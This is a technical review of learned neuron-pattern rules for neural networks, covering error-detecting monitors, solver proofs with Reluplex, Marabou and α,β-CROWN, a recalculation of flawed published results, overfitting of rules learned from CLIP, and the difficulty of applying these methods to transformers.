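SelfChecker, one of the rivals, uses the values in each layer to estimate which class an input most resembles. It raises an alarm if the estimates from most of the selected layers differ from the network's prediction. The other rival, DeepInfer, works backwards from the output through the network's weights to derive conditions on the input, then counts how many a new input violates. Prophecy uses a decision tree for each layer and combines the trees' results by voting. The researchers counted "uncertain" results as alarms.

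The researchers tested the monitors on 29 small networks for tabular data, such as bank records and diabetes tests, and on one image network for CIFAR10. Neither of the two monitors competing with Prophecy could handle the other's type of data, so the researchers modified both. Prophecy ran on all the networks without changes, but its results varied between runs until the researchers fixed the random seed.

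The CIFAR10 network is right about 80% of the time, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would also be right about 80% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Pinconschi and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, FP the number of correct outputs it flags, TN the number of correct outputs it leaves alone and FN the number of wrong outputs it misses. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

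On the tabular networks, the paper reports an average of 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. However, the underlying counts are inconsistent. The CIFAR10 network gets 1,955 test images wrong, and a monitor either flags or misses each of them, so TP and FN should add up to 1,955. They add up to 4,401 for DeepInfer and 1,860 for Prophecy. For both tools, FP and FN add up to 1,955 instead, and on all 29 tabular networks they also add up to the number of wrong outputs. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation code swapped TP and FP for these two tools, and so counted false alarms as successes.

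Swapping the two counts back gives the following results for CIFAR10. SelfChecker's counts were already consistent.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Published MCC | Recalculated MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 73% | 19% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DeepInfer, modified | 76% | 49% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy, original training data | 10% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

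On the tabular networks, the same correction lowers Prophecy's average from 0.31 to 0.21 and DeepInfer's from 0.41 to −0.05, which is no better than guessing. DeepInfer would have gained most from the error because it raises many alarms. Most outputs are correct, so random alarms are mostly false, and the swap turns false alarms into successes. If this explanation is right, the paper's conclusion that DeepInfer performs best on average is wrong.

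Some of SelfChecker's tabular results have a different problem, which a swap can't fix. Its counts imply 538 wrong outputs for each of the twelve bank-marketing networks, but the actual numbers range from 189 to 538. Its counts do match the actual numbers for the nine credit-risk networks, where SelfChecker and Prophecy both average about 0.18 after the correction and DeepInfer averages −0.15. SelfChecker clearly leads on CIFAR10, but its own developers supplied the network used in that test.

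Prophecy did poorly with the original training data because the CIFAR10 network makes few mistakes on its training images, so the trees have few examples of mistakes to learn from. When Pinconschi and colleagues instead gave Prophecy a balanced set of correct and incorrect predictions, it flagged most of the mistakes, but slightly more than half of its alarms were false. Its main advantage is speed. It checked the 10,000 test images in 26 seconds, while SelfChecker took over 22 minutes.

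The comparison omits an obvious baseline, the network's own confidence in its prediction. Pinconschi and colleagues excluded it because earlier studies had found it unreliable. But for the related task of deciding which inputs to test first, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) cites a finding that DeepGini, a quick score computed from the output probabilities, outperformed more elaborate measures of neuron activity. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether Prophecy's rules detect mistakes that the output probabilities would miss.

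More recently, some of the same researchers tried monitoring without neuron rules. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used a separate model trained on images and captions to describe what a network detects in an image, for example whether "metallic" fits better than "ears". Their monitor compares this description with typical ones for correct and incorrect predictions. On an image network with ten classes, it detected both ordinary mistakes and adversarial inputs with about 80% accuracy. The network, the data and the measure all differ from those in the 2024 study, so we can't tell from this figure which kind of monitor is better.

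## Proving a learned rule with a solver

A rule that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. A solver can determine whether the rule holds for every input that satisfies the pattern, including inputs that no dataset contains.

### From a rule to a query

As the first section explained, a solver tests a rule by searching for a counterexample. For a rule with pattern σ and postcondition P, this is an input X such that

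σ(X) and not P(F(X)).

An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that the rule is true, "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample, and a timeout means that the rule is neither proved nor disproved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same convention for the annual solver competition. Each specification defines a counterexample to a property, so a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

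If the postcondition is a predicted class, "not P" means that some other class scores at least as high. Checking this usually takes one query for each other class, as in the proof of the digit-1 NAP, and the rule is true only if all of these queries are unsatisfiable.

For the small network from the first section, take the pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" and the postcondition "class 1". Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for the value that leaves it. If we write s for the sums, the query consists of these constraints:

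- s₁₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s₁₂ = x₁ + x₂
- s₂₁ = 0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂ and s₂₂ = −0.5·N₁₁ + 0.1·N₁₂
- N = ReLU(s) for each of the four neurons
- N₁₁ > 0 and N₁₂ = 0 (the pattern)
- N₂₁ ≤ N₂₂ (the negated postcondition, since y₁ ≤ y₂ exactly when N₂₁ ≤ N₂₂)

The pattern makes s₂₁ positive and s₂₂ negative, so N₂₁ is positive and N₂₂ is 0. This contradicts the last constraint, so the query is unsatisfiable.

Because that constraint uses "≤", a tie counts as a counterexample. For the shorter pattern "N₁₂ off", the input (−1, 0) satisfies every constraint, because N₂₁ and N₂₂ are both 0 and the outputs tie. With "<", the query would be unsatisfiable, but this would prove only that class 2 never scores higher than class 1. Gopinath and colleagues use "<" in the text of their 2025 tool paper, so their proofs, as described, don't rule out ties. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network with many different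 weights, but the small network's outputs tie across whole regions of inputs.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check because it is a claim about infinitely many inputs. So when two tools in the competition disagree, Kaulen and colleagues accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns none. *Marabou Tutorial* lists an option that makes Marabou produce a proof of an "unsatisfiable" answer, but this option doesn't work with the mode that splits a query among several processes.

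### Why fixed neuron states help

A naive solver may have to try every combination of on and off states, and the small network has 16. The pattern above leaves four, and the remaining constraints then determine the second layer's states without any guessing.

Reluplex reduces the guessing by delaying it, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. It starts from values that may break some of the constraints, including the ReLU equations, and corrects them a few at a time. It guesses whether a neuron is on or off only if these corrections don't produce a solution, and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues found that many ReLUs never needed a guess, which reduced the search by an order of magnitude or more.

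A pattern removes some of the guesses from the start. As in the NAP proofs, N = s replaces the ReLU of a neuron marked on, while N = 0 and s ≤ 0 replace the ReLU of a neuron marked off. These constraints also narrow the possible sums in the next layer, which can determine the states of neurons that the pattern doesn't mention.

Numerical thresholds help the solver less because they don't always determine whether a neuron is on or off. One rule in Gopinath and colleagues' 2025 paper requires one neuron to be above 0.7, another to be at most −1.73, and a third to be at most 5.02. These values seem to come from before the ReLU, since they can be negative. If so, the first neuron must be on and the second off, but the third could be either, so the solver may still have to try both states.

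### Repairing a rule after a counterexample

If a proof fails, the researcher can add conditions to the pattern until the region contains no counterexample. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues did this in two steps.

1. Take all recorded inputs that satisfy the pattern. Find the other neurons in the layer that are in the same state for all of them, and add those states to the pattern.
2. If the proof still fails, choose one of these inputs and fix the whole layer in the states it has on that input.

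If neither step works, they discard the rule.

In the five-input example from the section on decision trees, a standard tree learner found the rule "N₁₂ off implies class 1", which fits all five inputs but is false. A solver could return the counterexample (−1, 0). N₁₂ is off for two of the five inputs, (0, −1) and (1, −1), and N₁₁ is on for both. Step 1 of the repair therefore adds "N₁₁ on", which gives the correct rule without new data or retraining.

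Step 1 applies the counting rule for NAPs at δ = 1 to one layer, using the inputs that support one rule. It never reduces the rule's support on the recorded data, because all the supporting inputs satisfy the new conditions by construction. The conditions may still exclude many new inputs.

Step 2 can lose most of the rule's support, since few other inputs may put the whole layer in exactly the same states. It can also fail, because inputs that share those states can still be in different classes. In the small network, "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on" fixes the entire first layer, but it holds for both (1, 0), which is in class 1, and (4, 3), which is in class 2.

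Neither step uses the counterexample. If the added neurons have the same states on the counterexample as on the supporting inputs, the counterexample also satisfies the longer pattern, and another solver call would be wasted. Running the network once on the counterexample is enough to check this.

### Proving the layer-5 rule for ACAS Xu

The best-known rule from the 2019 experiments is the "clear of conflict" pattern at layer 5 of an ACAS Xu network. The pattern covered 109,417 recorded inputs. Gopinath and colleagues couldn't prove the rule as the tree had learned it, so they strengthened it until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Reluplex then proved the stronger rule within 5 minutes.

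They therefore proved a different rule from the one they learned, and they don't report its support. They write that the proof took two refinement steps, but step 2 would have fixed all 50 neurons. If the 48 conditions came from step 1, the strengthened rule still covers all 109,417 inputs. If they came from some version of step 2, it could cover far fewer. Citing 109,417 as the coverage of a proved rule would therefore be a mistake.

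They also proved all 3,600 input properties they had extracted from this pattern. Each proof took one minute on average, so running them one after another would take 60 hours.

### Using a rule as a stepping stone

A learned rule can also help to prove a requirement that someone else has written. Suppose engineers want to show that all inputs in a region A lead to an output in B. If σ is a pattern at a hidden layer, they can prove

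A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B, and therefore A ⇒ B.

The proof of A ⇒ σ needs only the part of the network up to the pattern's layer. The proof of σ ⇒ B doesn't involve A, so engineers can reuse it for any other requirement with the same B.

Finding a σ that works for both proofs is difficult. Adding conditions to σ makes σ ⇒ B easier to prove but A ⇒ σ harder, because the solver must show that every input in A meets all of them. If the proof of A ⇒ σ fails, A ⇒ B may still be true, and the researcher may just need a different σ.

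Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three ACAS Xu requirements, whose definitions they later corrected. Each requires the output "clear of conflict" throughout a region of input space. For each region, they looked for the "clear of conflict" pattern that covered the most recorded inputs there, and they selected the same layer-5 pattern all three times.

The first region contains encounters at a distance between 36,000 and 60,760, with both aircraft flying fast and in almost exactly opposite directions. All 195 recorded "clear of conflict" inputs in this region satisfied the pattern. Reluplex took 5 minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern implies the advisory and 2 minutes to prove that the region implies the pattern. Including the 4.5 minutes spent learning patterns for all layers, the total is 11.5 minutes, compared with about 31 minutes to prove the requirement directly.

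For the other two requirements, the pattern covered only part of the region.

| | Requirement 2 | Requirement 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs in the region that satisfy the pattern | 5,276 of 7,618 | 256 of 441 |
| Direct proof | no answer after 12 hours | about 5 hours |
| Covered part, in parallel | 1 hour | within 6 minutes |
| Longest job for the remainder | 2 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |

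The researchers split each region into the covered inputs and the rest. For the covered inputs, they recorded the states of all neurons up to layer 5, which gave a list of closed patterns. They then proved in parallel that each pattern, together with A, implies the advisory. Each pattern fixes the states of 250 of the network's 300 neurons, so only the states of the 50 neurons in the last hidden layer were not fixed. For the rest, they computed a box inside the region of each closed pattern, divided the part of A outside these boxes into pieces, and ran one solver job per piece.

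The learned pattern was less useful as a stepping stone here than it was for the first requirement. It implied the advisory only after the researchers strengthened it, so they couldn't use it as the middle step and had to prove the advisory separately for each closed pattern. The learned pattern only helped them choose where to cut the region. They also compared many parallel jobs on an eight-core server with a single direct run, and didn't report the total computing time. Cutting the region into arbitrary pieces might have saved some of the same time.

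The timings also date from 2019 and were obtained with Reluplex. In the 2025 competition, which included ACAS Xu, the time limits for all queries in a benchmark could total at most six hours, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The 2019 run of requirement 2 had produced no answer after twelve hours. In their 2025 paper, Gopinath and colleagues still recommend splitting proofs this way but give no new timings, so it is unclear how much time a learned pattern would save with a current solver.

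### How the 2025 tool proves its rules

The current version of Prophecy calls Marabou itself and checks a learned rule on only part of the input space. It first selects the rule with the highest support for the chosen class. It then finds the smallest and largest values of each input dimension and each neuron in the layer across the recorded inputs that satisfy the rule. The solver searches only within these ranges. If it can't rule out every rival class, the tool restricts the search further, in up to three rounds.

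| Round | Inputs the solver considers | Layer values the solver considers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | within the observed ranges | within the observed ranges |
| 2 | within the observed ranges | exactly those of one supporting input |
| 3 | exactly that input | exactly those of that input |

After each round, the tool drops the classes it has ruled out and continues with the others. It treats a timeout like a counterexample.

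Gopinath and colleagues call the ranges "over-approximation boxes" because they contain all the supporting inputs in the data. But the ranges are narrower than the rule itself. They lie within the rule's thresholds, since every supporting input meets those thresholds, and they also limit the neurons that the rule leaves out. So even a proof in round 1 establishes the rule only for inputs within these ranges.

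The tool can certify a false rule. In the section on decision trees, thresholds gave the rule "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ at most 4, implies class 1", which the input (2, 1) showed to be false. The rule's supporting inputs are (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), so the observed ranges are 1 to 2 for N₁₁ and 0 to 1 for N₁₂. The network predicts class 1 whenever N₁₁ is greater than 0.4·N₁₂. Within these ranges, N₁₁ is at least 1 and 0.4·N₁₂ is at most 0.4, so the query in round 1 is unsatisfiable. The query excludes the counterexample (2, 1) because its N₁₂ value is 3, which the rule allows but is outside the observed range.

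Round 3 always succeeds because the only input left is a recorded one, for which the network is already known to predict the right class. Gopinath and colleagues include this round to guarantee that the algorithm ends with a proof, but this proof gives no more information than running the network once. A user who reads that Prophecy has proved a rule therefore needs to know which round produced the proof.

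Gopinath and colleagues report two proof attempts on an MNIST network. The solver proved the rule for the digit 5 in round 1, after 15 seconds. This rule appears to limit the ten scores that determine the prediction, and its thresholds alone put the score for 5 above those of eight other digits. Only the digit 9 needs a solver, since its score may be as high as 2,664. The 15-second proof is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to prove a rule about a hidden layer.

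The rule for the digit 2 is a better test. It fixes the on/off states of 15 of the 32 neurons in the layer before. In round 1, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. The result is a partial guarantee that, within the observed ranges, the network never classifies a matching image as any digit from 4 to 9.

Such a guarantee doesn't cover an image if even one of its 784 pixels falls outside the observed range. If new images that satisfy the digit-5 rule resemble the 4,332 that support it, the chance that a given value falls outside their range is at most 2 in 4,333. Adding this up over 784 pixels and ten neurons gives at most a 37% chance that an image falls outside the region, so the guarantee should apply to at least 63% of new images that satisfy the rule. For the digit-2 rule, which has only 917 supporting images, the same calculation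 gives no useful limit. The tool has an option for measuring the coverage of a proved region, but Gopinath and colleagues don't report this figure for either rule.

They also show how to set up a proof for an ACAS Xu rule learned with thresholds, but not whether Marabou completed it.

For their airfoil network, the postcondition depends on the true noise level, which isn't available to the solver, so they replaced it with a condition on the output alone. They took the range of outputs among the supporting inputs, widened it by 0.192 at each end, and used the solver to check that the output stays within that range. This condition is much weaker than the original postcondition. If the supporting outputs ran from 110 to 130, an estimate of 129 would pass even if the true value were 112.

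### Monitoring the ranges in use

Restricting a proof to observed ranges is reasonable if users can tell when an input falls outside those ranges. Cheng, Huang and colleagues built a method around this idea in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020). They applied it to a network from Audi that uses camera images to compute the next point an autonomous car should drive to.

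They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". An image network like this can have millions of neurons, so they analysed only the layers after a chosen layer close to the output. A proof then has to cover all the values that the chosen layer can take.

The simplest option is to allow any values. This is safe, but it produces counterexamples that no input can cause. In the small network, "N₂₁ on" is a correct rule for class 1. But if we ignore the first layer and let N₂₁ = 1 and N₂₂ = 2, the network predicts class 2, although no input gives these values. Computing limits on the layer's values from all possible images is more precise, but it still includes random noise and other images that a car's camera would never record.

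Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the range of each neuron on the training images and proved the statement within these ranges. The proof applies only if the neurons stay inside these ranges. While the car is driving, a monitor checks this for every image and raises a warning if a neuron leaves its range. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

A separate range for each neuron was often too coarse for a proof. Suppose two neurons both vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. Their ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. So the researchers sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighboring neurons. This excludes such combinations and is quick to check while the network is running.

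The same monitor would repair the false rule from the small network. If it limited N₁₁ to between 1 and 2 and N₁₂ to between 0 and 1, it would flag the counterexample (2, 1). It would also flag (3, −1), where N₁₁ = 4 and N₁₂ = 2, although the network follows the rule there. The guarantee therefore comes with false alarms, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how many their monitor raised. Their training images came from one stretch of a German motorway, so a different road could well trigger it.

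Prophecy's monitor counts the rules an input satisfies but doesn't check the ranges used in a proof. Without this check, which would be simple to add, a user can't tell whether a proof applies to a given input.

### What a proof doesn't settle

A learned rule can describe a mistake, as with the 1s that a network classified as 2s, and a solver can't detect this because it isn't given the correct answers. This is a serious objection to calling learned rules specifications, since engineers normally use a specification to find out whether a system is wrong.

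The missing standard has to come from outside the network, for example from labels. As the previous section showed for the digit 1, labelled held-out images can give an upper bound on how often a proved pattern matches the wrong digit. This evidence is only statistical, but it can reveal a rule that specifies an error.

Experts can also review rules themselves if the inputs have a clear meaning. Gopinath and colleagues turned ACAS Xu patterns into boxes of input values and showed them to specialists. One box covers distances from 31,900 to 37,976, with ranges or fixed values for the angles and speeds, and requires the output "clear of conflict". They also used a solver to find which measurements a layer-2 pattern depends on. Starting from one input, they dropped a measurement whenever the remaining ones still guaranteed the pattern. For an intruder at a distance of 48,608 and certain angles,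 the speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant. The specialists confirmed that these properties were valid and new to them.

However, the experts' judgment that an advisory is right doesn't prove that the network always gives it. The researchers also computed boxes for patterns with high support that the solver hadn't proved within 12 hours. One of the approved boxes probably came from such a pattern, because it requires "strong left" and all 3,600 proved properties were for "clear of conflict".

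Independent requirements avoid the objection. When a learned pattern is an intermediate step in proving that A implies B, people who know the task have written A and B, so the pattern itself doesn't have to make sense to anyone. Cheng and colleagues extended this to requirements that nobody can write in terms of pixels. People labelled images by whether the road bends to the right, and the researchers trained a small additional network to recognise right bends from the neurons of the chosen layer. The solver then searched for layer values that the additional network classifies as a right bend but that lead to an unsafe suggestion.

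This approach works only as well as the additional network. If that network misses a right bend in an image, the proof doesn't cover that image, so the guarantee becomes statistical. For some conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the network did hardly better than chance, probably because layers close to the output no longer contain information that the output doesn't need.

Within these limits, the researchers proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there, and they suspect the cause is a flaw in the network. A rule learned from the network's own outputs probably wouldn't reveal such a flaw, because if the network often suggested driving straight in right-hand bends, the tree would have learned that as a rule.

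## Why the method is hard to apply to large networks

The largest network with a proved pattern in the work described so far has 2,568 ReLU neurons, which is tiny by current standards. This is partly because solvers are slow, but two other problems would remain even with a faster solver. A large network has so many neurons that a decision tree can fit its training data by coincidence, and conditions on single neurons poorly match the way a network combines them.

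### Which networks have proved patterns

| Network | Neurons | What a solver has proved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | A strengthened layer-5 rule, for every input |
| MNIST, four layers of 256 | 1,024 | Patterns for single digits, for every image |
| MNIST, six layers of 256 | 1,536 | One digit's pattern, within 0.3 of one image |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 2,568 | Class patterns, near single images and against one wrong label |
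| VGG-19, fully connected layers | 8,192 | Nothing |
| CLIP, one layer | 263,168 values | Nothing |

The last two rows count only the layers that the researchers examined, so the full networks are larger still.

The proofs cover less as the networks grow. The two MNIST networks give a rough idea of how quickly computation time rises. With patterns at δ = 1.00 and neighborhoods of ε = 0.05, Geng and colleagues ran 54 searches on the four-layer network, and Marabou timed out on 11 of them. On the six-layer network, it timed out on all nine. But those nine searches concern a single image, and at δ = 0.99 Marabou completed all of them even for ε = 0.3.

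Geng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that verifying patterns was "currently impossible" for VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs. They computed patterns for five classes, using only the fully connected layers. The counting rule produced patterns of 691 to 1,978 neurons, which cover between 29% and 40% of the test images in their class. The table of results has an error, because it lists coverage for "acorn squash" as falling from 29% to 26% when the pattern was shortened, and removing conditions from a pattern cannot lower its coverage.

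"Learning Formal Specifications of Neural Networks from the States of Their Neurons" tests its patterns with adversarial examples instead of proving them. The test started from images that satisfy their class's pattern and used 100 altered copies of each, all misclassified by the network. None of the copies satisfied the pattern. This is encouraging, but the attacks, as described, were designed only to change the prediction. A counterexample must change the prediction and still satisfy the pattern, so a fair test would use an attack designed to do both. The result is even less surprising for the patterns from OptAdvPrune, which selects neurons so that the pattern excludes adversarial examples.

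### What current solvers can handle

Every proof in the table used Reluplex or Marabou, and neither is among the 13 tools in the latest solver competition. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025, and a tool called α,β-CROWN came first (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

α,β-CROWN relies on bound propagation. It computes limits on each neuron's value from the limits on the previous layer, and it runs these calculations on graphics processors. The small network from the first section shows why this helps. Suppose that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −1.1 and −0.9. The sum entering N₁₁ is then between 1.8 and 2.2, so N₁₁ is always on. The sum entering N₁₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so N₁₂ may be on or off, but its value is at most 0.2. In the second layer, the sum entering N₂₁ is at least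 0.5·1.8 − 0.2·0.2 = 0.86, and the sum entering N₂₂ is at most −0.5·1.8 + 0.1·0.2 = −0.88. N₂₁ is therefore on, N₂₂ is off, and the network predicts class 1 throughout this neighborhood. The proof never had to guess the state of N₁₂.

If the inputs can be any pair of numbers, the limits settle none of the four neurons. Success on a large network therefore depends heavily on the property. The 2026 benchmarks include a 16-layer VGG network and a vision transformer. The developers of α,β-CROWN entered it in all of the benchmarks, but that doesn't mean it solved them. The typical query that Ladner and colleagues describe also concerns a small neighborhood around one image, while a class pattern has to hold for images that differ in almost every pixel. They write that neural network verification as a whole "remains an open problem".

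When a solver checks a pattern, it has to rely mostly on the neuron conditions, rather than a small neighborhood of inputs, to limit its search. The 745-neuron pattern for the digit 1 leaves 279 of the 1,024 neurons free, which gives a naive solver about 10⁸⁴ combinations of states. Coarsen shortens the pattern to 491 neurons, which leaves 533 free and about 10¹⁶⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but removing conditions to make a pattern cover more images still leaves them with fewer conditions to limit the search.

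α,β-CROWN might still extend the range of provable patterns. When its limits are too loose, it splits the problem into one case with a certain neuron on and another with it off, and uses each condition to tighten the limits. A pattern is a list of exactly such conditions, so the tool could in principle start from the pattern instead of having to find the splits itself. The competition's specifications only constrain inputs and outputs, but a user could get around this by adding the relevant hidden neurons to the network's outputs. The studies of neuron patterns described here haven't tried this, so their results don't show how far a modern solver could get.

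The other option is to analyse only the layers after the pattern, as Cheng and colleagues did for Audi's network. The size of the earlier layers then doesn't matter, but the proof holds only while a monitor confirms that the neurons stay within their recorded ranges.

### Rules that fit by chance

Learning rules takes much less computation than proving them, so Prophecy can run even on large networks. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues applied it to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits it best. It correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 images of cars and trucks, and the researchers looked for rules that separate its correct answers from its mistakes.

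Prophecy took 81 seconds to learn rules from 400 images that CLIP classified correctly and the 97 that it got wrong. The data for each image consisted of 263,168 values from the 18th layer of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP cuts an image into 256 patches and adds one position that represents the whole image, and each of these 257 positions has 1,024 values.

| | Rule for "correct" | Rule for "incorrect" |
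|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 6 | 3 |
| Training images that satisfy it | 277 | 21 |
| Training precision | 100% | 100% |
| Training recall | 92.33% | 43.75% |
| Test precision | 66.99% | 36.36% |
| Test recall | 69.00% | 8.16% |

The percentages imply the underlying counts. If 277 images are 92.33% of the correct training images, there were 300 correct training images, and if 21 are 43.75% of the incorrect ones, there were 48 incorrect images. That leaves 100 correct and 49 incorrect images for the test. A recall of 69% means 69 correct test images satisfied the first rule, and a precision of 66.99% means 103 test images satisfied it in total.

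CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, so 103 images picked at random would include 69.1 correctly classified ones on average. The rule for "correct" matched 103 images, and CLIP had classified 69 of them correctly. The rule matched 69% of the correctly classified images and 69% of the misclassified ones (34 of 49), so whether an image satisfies it doesn't help predict whether CLIP classified that image correctly. The rule for "incorrect" did no better. It was right for 4 of 11 images, and 11 random images would include 3.6 mistakes on average.

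The test results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' conclusion that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic" behind the model's behavior. The first rule's reported average F1 score of 82% is the mean of 96.01% on the training data and 67.98% on the test data. A rule with no conditions, which every image satisfies, would score 80.3% on the same test data.

In an appendix, the researchers report trying to improve the rules by dividing the images into four groups and learning a rule for each. The same arithmetic gives these counts for the test set.

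| Group | Images in the group | Images that satisfy its rule | Of these, in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, classified correctly | 50 | 44 | 26 |
| Trucks, classified correctly | 50 | 46 | 27 |
| Cars, misclassified | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| Trucks, misclassified | 28 | 7 | 3 |

The first two rules have a precision of about 59%, well above the 34% expected by chance. But they could achieve this just by distinguishing cars from trucks, and CLIP's own classification does that better. CLIP classifies 78 of the test images as cars, and 50 of these are cars. Using this classification as the rule for finding correctly classified cars therefore gives 64% precision and 100% recall, compared with 59% and 52% for the learned rule. For trucks, CLIP's classification has 70% precision. The rules for mistakes were right four times, where chance would give two, but these counts are too small to distinguish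 the rules from chance.

A rule that fits 277 images perfectly can still be worthless, because in a large layer some neurons can match labels by chance. Suppose a layer has 263,168 neurons that switch on and off at random, independently of each other and of the image. Each neuron has a 1 in 2¹⁸ (1 in 262,144) chance of matching a given labelling of 18 images. We should therefore expect about one neuron to match all 18 labels, whatever they are.

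Using thresholds makes it easier for a rule to fit the training data by chance. The training set had 48 mistakes among 348 images. If all 263,168 values were random, we would expect about 2.7 of them to have only mistakes among their six highest or six lowest images. A single threshold could then isolate six mistakes with perfect training precision. The learned rule isolates 21 mistakes with three conditions, and the tree could choose among all the values for each condition. Real activations are correlated, so the tree has fewer distinct choices, but the test results look just like chance.

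The limit for selected rules, from the section on testing, supports the same conclusion. For each condition in the tree, there are 263,168 values, up to 347 thresholds and two directions to choose from, or about 180 million options. With six conditions and 277 matching images, the upper limit on the rule's violation rate is about 34%, even for new images that resemble the training data. Only 14% of all the training images were mistakes, so the rule's perfect training record doesn't guarantee a mistake rate below average. For the MNIST rule for the digit 5, which has twelve conditions on a layer of ten neurons and 4,332 matching images, the same calculation gives a limit of about 4%.

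More data would help, but accurate models rarely make mistakes. CLIP made one for every 53 images, so collecting 1,000 mistakes would take about 53,000 labelled images. Rules for the predicted class don't have this problem, because every image provides an example without a human label, and CLIP might well have useful rules of that kind. An easy way to check the rules for any postcondition is to shuffle the labels and learn the rules again. If the shuffled labels give rules with similar support, the original rules are not evidence of anything in the network.

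### Boundaries that single-neuron conditions can't follow

Even with unlimited data and an instant solver, a rule can only represent the boundaries that its conditions allow. The small network predicts class 1 exactly when N₁₂ < 2.5·N₁₁. As the section on decision trees showed, this boundary is a slanted line, while a rule with thresholds can only mark out a rectangle.

Suppose that N₁₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and N₁₂ from 0 to 2.5, with all combinations equally likely. The single condition N₁₂ < 2.5·N₁₁ covers the whole class 1 region, but one rectangle can cover at most half of it. Several rectangles form a staircase under the line. With k evenly spaced rules, the staircase covers k/(k + 1) of the region, so it takes nine rules to cover 90% and 99 to cover 99%.

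The problem gets worse as more neurons matter. Suppose that a class depends on whether the sum of d neurons, all of them at least 0, stays below some limit. The largest box that fits inside this region covers a share of

d!/dᵈ.

When a diagonal boundary cuts off a corner of the activation space, the largest axis-aligned box that fits inside that corner fills 50% of it for two neurons but only 0.04% for ten. Real activations are not spread evenly, and tight clusters of similar inputs can fit into a box, which is how one rule can cover 80% of the 5s in MNIST. But diagonal boundaries are normal in neural networks because each output score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and large networks usually have hundreds or thousands of neurons in that layer.

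Geng and colleagues warn that their own patterns have a related weakness, since on/off states may be too coarse to prove some properties. Earlier, in 2022, they suggested splitting "on" into values up to 1 and values above 1. In the small network, this would allow the correct rule "N₁₁ above 1, N₁₂ at most 1", but it still only divides each neuron's values into three ranges instead of two.

A solver can handle a condition on a weighted sum of neurons as easily as one on a single neuron, because both are linear. But a tree that can combine any neurons with any weights is harder to learn reliably, because it has far more ways to fit its data by chance. Allowing such combinations would therefore worsen the overfitting that is already a problem in a layer like CLIP's.

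### What changes in transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches. Geng and colleagues left transformers to future work in 2022, and Gopinath and colleagues did the same for large language models in 2025. Three features of these networks undermine the theory from the first section.

Many transformers use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, commonly GELU, which multiplies the incoming sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It turns 1 into 0.84, −1 into −0.16 and −3 into −0.004, so a neuron with a negative sum outputs a small negative number instead of zero. One can still define "on" as a positive sum, but fixing that state no longer makes the neuron linear, so a full pattern doesn't reduce the proof to a linear program.

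Attention causes a deeper problem because it multiplies values that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network only multiplies neurons' values by fixed weights. For each token, an attention head computes a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to mix information from the tokens. Suppose that the query and the key are single numbers and a pattern requires their product to be at most 1. The pairs (4, 0.2) and (0.2, 4) satisfy this, since both have a product of 0.8, but their midpoint, (2.1, 2.1), has a product of 4.41. The region that satisfies the pattern is therefore not convex, and no choice of on and off states for other neurons can make it convex.

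The number of values in a layer also varies with the length of the input. A condition on the fifth token has no meaning for a sentence of four tokens, and adding a word at the start shifts all the others. This problem didn't arise in the CLIP experiment because every image has 257 positions, but the rules still depend on location. If the values are numbered position by position, as is usual, both rules start with a value that belongs to one patch near the center of the image. The same feature in another patch would be a different "neuron", so a rule learned from centered cars may not apply to a car at the edge.

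Proofs about transformers are still possible. Bound propagation can bound products and smooth functions as well as ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN uses it to support transformers. But patterns lose the advantage they had in ReLU networks, where each condition fixed the state of one ReLU so the solver didn't have to try both.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit of predicates

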